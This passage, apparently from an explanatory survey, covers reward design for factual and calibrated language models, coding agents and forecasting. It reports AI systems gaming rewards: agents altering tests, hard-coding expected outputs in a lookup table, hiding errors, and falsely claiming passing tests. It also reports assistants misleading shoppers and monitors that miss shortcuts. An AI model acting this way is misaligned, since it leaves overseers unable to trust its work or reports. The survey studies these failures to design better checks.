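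The measured results were less favourable than that but still good. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while the share of correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The model answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions. In one test with the strength of the penalty, β, set to 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

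The rule also lets through made-up claims that no retrieved page mentions. The researchers excluded prompts for which they found fewer than three web pages, so the model got little training on subjects the web hardly covers, where made-up claims are hardest to catch.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward for correctness alone encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of doubt. Preference reward models can make this worse by giving hedged answers lower scores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and used the reward

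reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The term (q − c)² is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts.

Consider a model that is right 60% of the time. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 95%, it earns almost 1 when right but −0.90 when wrong, and the average drops to about 0.24. In general, if p is the true chance of being right,

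average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. That reward is then p², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest 60% answer would receive an average penalty of 0.24. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar effect in training on forecasts. With only the Brier score as its reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for accuracy cut this to about 4%.

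Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another common measure, can favour wrong answers even when combined with a reward for correctness. In the 60% example, an honest answer would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would earn 0.

To test their reward, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

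| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34, so the improvement came mainly from the training.

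On unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Confidence can also be well calibrated but uninformative. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader find the errors. On HotpotQA, the trained model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

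The method needs questions with known answers, and a single confidence figure is of little use to a reader of a report that makes fifty claims. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Running the code

Running a program can expose errors that a confident explanation hides. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly invented functions for an existing software library and explained them confidently. A program that calls a nonexistent function will usually fail when it reaches the call.

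Developers therefore often reward coding agents for passing tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) built coding tasks from real changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task's tests had to fail on the old code and pass after the human programmer's fix. The agent earned the reward if its own fix passed the tests.

An agent can also pass the tests by altering them or by finding the original fix online. The Qwen Team trained two versions of its model, one with a monitor that inspected the agent's commands and lowered the reward for such shortcuts, and one without. The figures are averages over three benchmarks.

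| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would choose the model that takes more shortcuts. This evaluation also relied on the monitor to identify shortcuts, so any it missed count as legitimate passes. The Qwen Team kept adding new shortcuts to its list during training as the model found them.

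Hidden tests can reveal more than visible ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an entire operating system. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would.

Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but they often scored much lower on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

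In the worst case, the agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Instead, it stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The automatic search kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it chose the lookup table.

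Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but a program written without cheating can also fail when features are hard to combine. They found that deliberate cheating was rare. The gap is therefore a better measure of how much visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents cheat. More capable models had smaller gaps, so agents newer than these early-2026 ones may do better.

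When the researchers made the visible tests more thorough by adding ones that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler.

### Untidy inputs and faults

Another way to improve tests is to look for inputs that break bad programs. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained to write such tests. The model is given a faulty program and is rewarded if a known correct program passes its test and the faulty one fails. A crash or an endless loop counts as a failure, which encourages the model to try unusual inputs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also builds tests from faulty programs. The main limitation of this approach, according to that paper, is that real projects often have no correct solution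 to compare with.

Engineers also damage working software on purpose to test how well it handles faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) used language models to insert realistic faults into OpenStack, a cloud-computing system, and ran the altered code on a testbed. The study compared ways of creating faults and did not train a model to write sturdier programs, but a developer could base a reward on how well a program handles inserted faults.

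To test the clinic's import program, an evaluator could take 100 real appointment records, damage seven in known ways, and give the reward only if the program imports the other 93 and reports the seven it could not read. A program that discarded the seven and showed a green tick would get no reward. But the test would cover only the kinds of damage the evaluator thought of.

Web pages are harder to test because appearance matters as well as function. When the Qwen Team used judges that read the code and looked at screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then used a judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms in a real browser and scored what happened. Training on this reward gave better results and kept code length stable. This judge is also a model and scores pages partly on appearance, so its visual preferences can still affect the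 reward.

### What passing tests leaves out

Tests rarely measure whether another programmer can read and maintain the code. In an example from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), an agent had to make an addition function work for several types of number. One solution copied the function for each type and passed every test, but anyone who later changed the function would have to change every copy.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) compared two ways of grading refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks if graded by tests alone. Scores were much lower when the grading also used checklists based on professional code review, which covered things like whether the agent had cleaned up leftover files.

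Rewarding readability directly is difficult. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of quality measures, reports that models trained to score the readability of human-written code agreed only weakly with developers' ratings of AI-written Java. A reward based on these models could favour code that merely looks tidy.

Tests also often miss code that hides errors. *AIRA* (2026) describes AI-written programs that catch an error, hide it and keep running, as the clinic's program did. The paper presents this as a pattern that engineers notice, which is weaker evidence than a count. The pattern is plausible, though, because a program that hides errors earns the same reward as one that reports them when the tests only check normal use.

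A coding agent's report on its own work needs a separate check. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, includes a check for cases where the agent says the tests pass but no test run had passed. The developers recorded these claims without treating them as conclusive evidence of reward hacking, whereas they did treat the weakening of certain tests as conclusive.

Human reviewers don't always demand evidence either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 attempts by coding agents to make software faster. Only 11% included a speed test or benchmark, and 63% changed no tests at all. Reviewers accepted 51% of the fixes with a speed test and 58% of those with no test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the speed tests were useless. One allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code already finished in about 41 microseconds, so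 it would have passed without the fix.

### Feedback after the consequences

Some outputs can't be checked when the user receives them but can be judged later by their effects. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to shopping assistants like those in their experiment on misleading claims. Before rating the assistant, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought really has 8K resolution. This reduces partial observability, because the evaluator no longer has to guess about the hidden feature.

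The simulated outcome depends on the product and the customer's choice, so the assistant can't improve it by exaggerating. A language model acted as the evaluator during training. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on delayed feedback.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
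| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants before they learned the outcome, so ratings collected at that point would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter more than the rater's care or skill, at least for this kind of task.

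Delayed feedback covers only what the outcome reveals. In the study, people who bought nothing got no new information, so they couldn't discover that the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. The simulation also has to be accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to exploit the simulator's errors, since its words don't affect them, but training could still teach it to recommend a product that is good only in the simulation. They also note that one simulated outcome may not capture consequences over many stages.

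### Forecasts scored by events

Forecasting replaces the simulated outcome with a real one. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model only the information available before a certain date, asked for the probability of a later event, and scored the forecast once the result was known. Training Qwen3-32B this way improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times larger.

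Rewarding forecasts for matching what happens gives no advantage to polish, because a persuasive explanation can't change the outcome. But this reward doesn't depend on the explanation, which may be wrong even when the forecast is good.

A single event is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If something with a 70% chance happens, a forecast of 95% scores better than the correct forecast of 70%. Over many such events, the 70% forecast does better, with an average penalty of 0.21 compared with 0.27 for the 95% forecast. Developers therefore need many questions, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes rewards from real events as sparse and delayed.

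Forecasts about past events can be scored immediately, but the model may have read about those events during its original training. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by using questions whose answers are not yet known. It trained agents for eight days in a row, and their forecasts improved on 500 questions. The trial was short and could include only events that resolved quickly.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that too much training on the same questions can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. The model may memorize how those questions turned out, so that extreme forecasts earn the highest reward on them but are overconfident on new questions.

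### Omission and proportion

Checking claims one at a time would not catch the omission in the laboratory director's summary. Suppose that summary contains ten true claims, and a fairer one also contains ten but includes the nine failures. Both score 0.91 on the precision term in the Meta researchers' reward, and both get full marks under the all-or-nothing rule because neither contradicts the records. If the reward also includes a judge's opinion, that opinion decides between them, and the judge may prefer the more upbeat summary.

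The same problem affects histories and biographies. A history of a company could describe its founding in nine accurate paragraphs and mention a major fraud in half a sentence. Each claim would pass a fact-check, but the reader would get the wrong idea of what mattered.

One remedy is to list in advance what an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that uses a checklist of facts prepared before training. If the list included the nine failed runs, a developer could penalize a summary for leaving them out. Someone still has to choose the items and their weights. The system also adds a score from a preference reward model to keep answers readable, which gives raters' taste some influence again.

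A developer could also test what a summary leads people to believe. A reader who had seen only the summary would estimate the share of runs that worked, and the summary's reward would fall by the squared error of that estimate. The true share is 2 in 11, or 18%, so a guess of 20% would barely lower the reward, while a guess of 90% would lower it by about 0.52. This would apply the logic of the Brier score to proportions, but it would cover only the questions the developer thought to ask.

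Each description of a person can be plausible while the set as a whole is misleading, as with images of workers in an occupation. Rewarding each description separately can't correct this.

A reward for correct answers can even make a model reflect a group's views less accurately. Suppose 70% of a group answer yes to a survey question, and a model earns a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member. The model earns an average of 0.70 points by always saying yes, but only 0.58 by saying yes 70% of the time, as the group does, so the reward favours leaving out the minority's answer.

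Training on the real answers avoids this, because a model that imitates them does best when its probabilities match the group's. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four small language models and three large social surveys. They compared how often two answers from a model matched with how often answers from two people in the same demographic group did. Before training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on about 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human level on every survey.

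This was supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward. Using the agreement measure itself as a reward could give poor results, because the chance of agreement is 58% whether a group splits 70 to 30 for a proposal or against it. A model could therefore match the variety of people's answers exactly while reversing their opinion. A better reward would compare the model's share of each answer with the group's.

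Real data can also be the wrong target. Survey answers show only what people told an interviewer, and a survey that reached few members of a group gives a poor picture of how people in that group differ from one another.

### What checking costs

Checking an answer takes far more time and computing power than asking a reward model for a score. The original version of VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cut this to under five seconds by running many checks at once, but it needed 32 high-end GPUs for the checks alone, as many as it used to update the model. The paper cites an estimate of $4 per answer for human checking and gives the cost as the reason for not doing any.

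Checks that take less work cover less. The all-or-nothing rule is two to four times faster than checking claims one by one, partly because it looks only for contradictions. Tests for code take little work to run once they exist, but each covers only the behaviour its author had in mind. Developers may also prefer tasks that are easy to check. The Qwen Team notes that researchers rewrite tasks to suit automatic tests and filter out those that are hard to test this way, which leaves a gap between training and the open-ended work that users want.

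Checks also reproduce errors from their sources. Some of the tests that the Qwen Team collected required a program to repeat a spelling mistake from the original code, so a program with the correct spelling would fail. Others tested something unrelated to the task. The team built a model to filter out such tests, but it also misjudged whether some tests matched their instructions.

Small errors in the check matter more when one objection cancels the whole reward. Suppose the check wrongly finds a contradiction in 2% of true claims, and these errors are independent. An entirely accurate answer with five claims would pass 90% of the time, but one with thirty would pass only 55% of the time, so training would favour the shorter answer. If the web pages repeat a popular misconception, the check will penalize the correct answer every time, and training will teach the model to avoid that answer.
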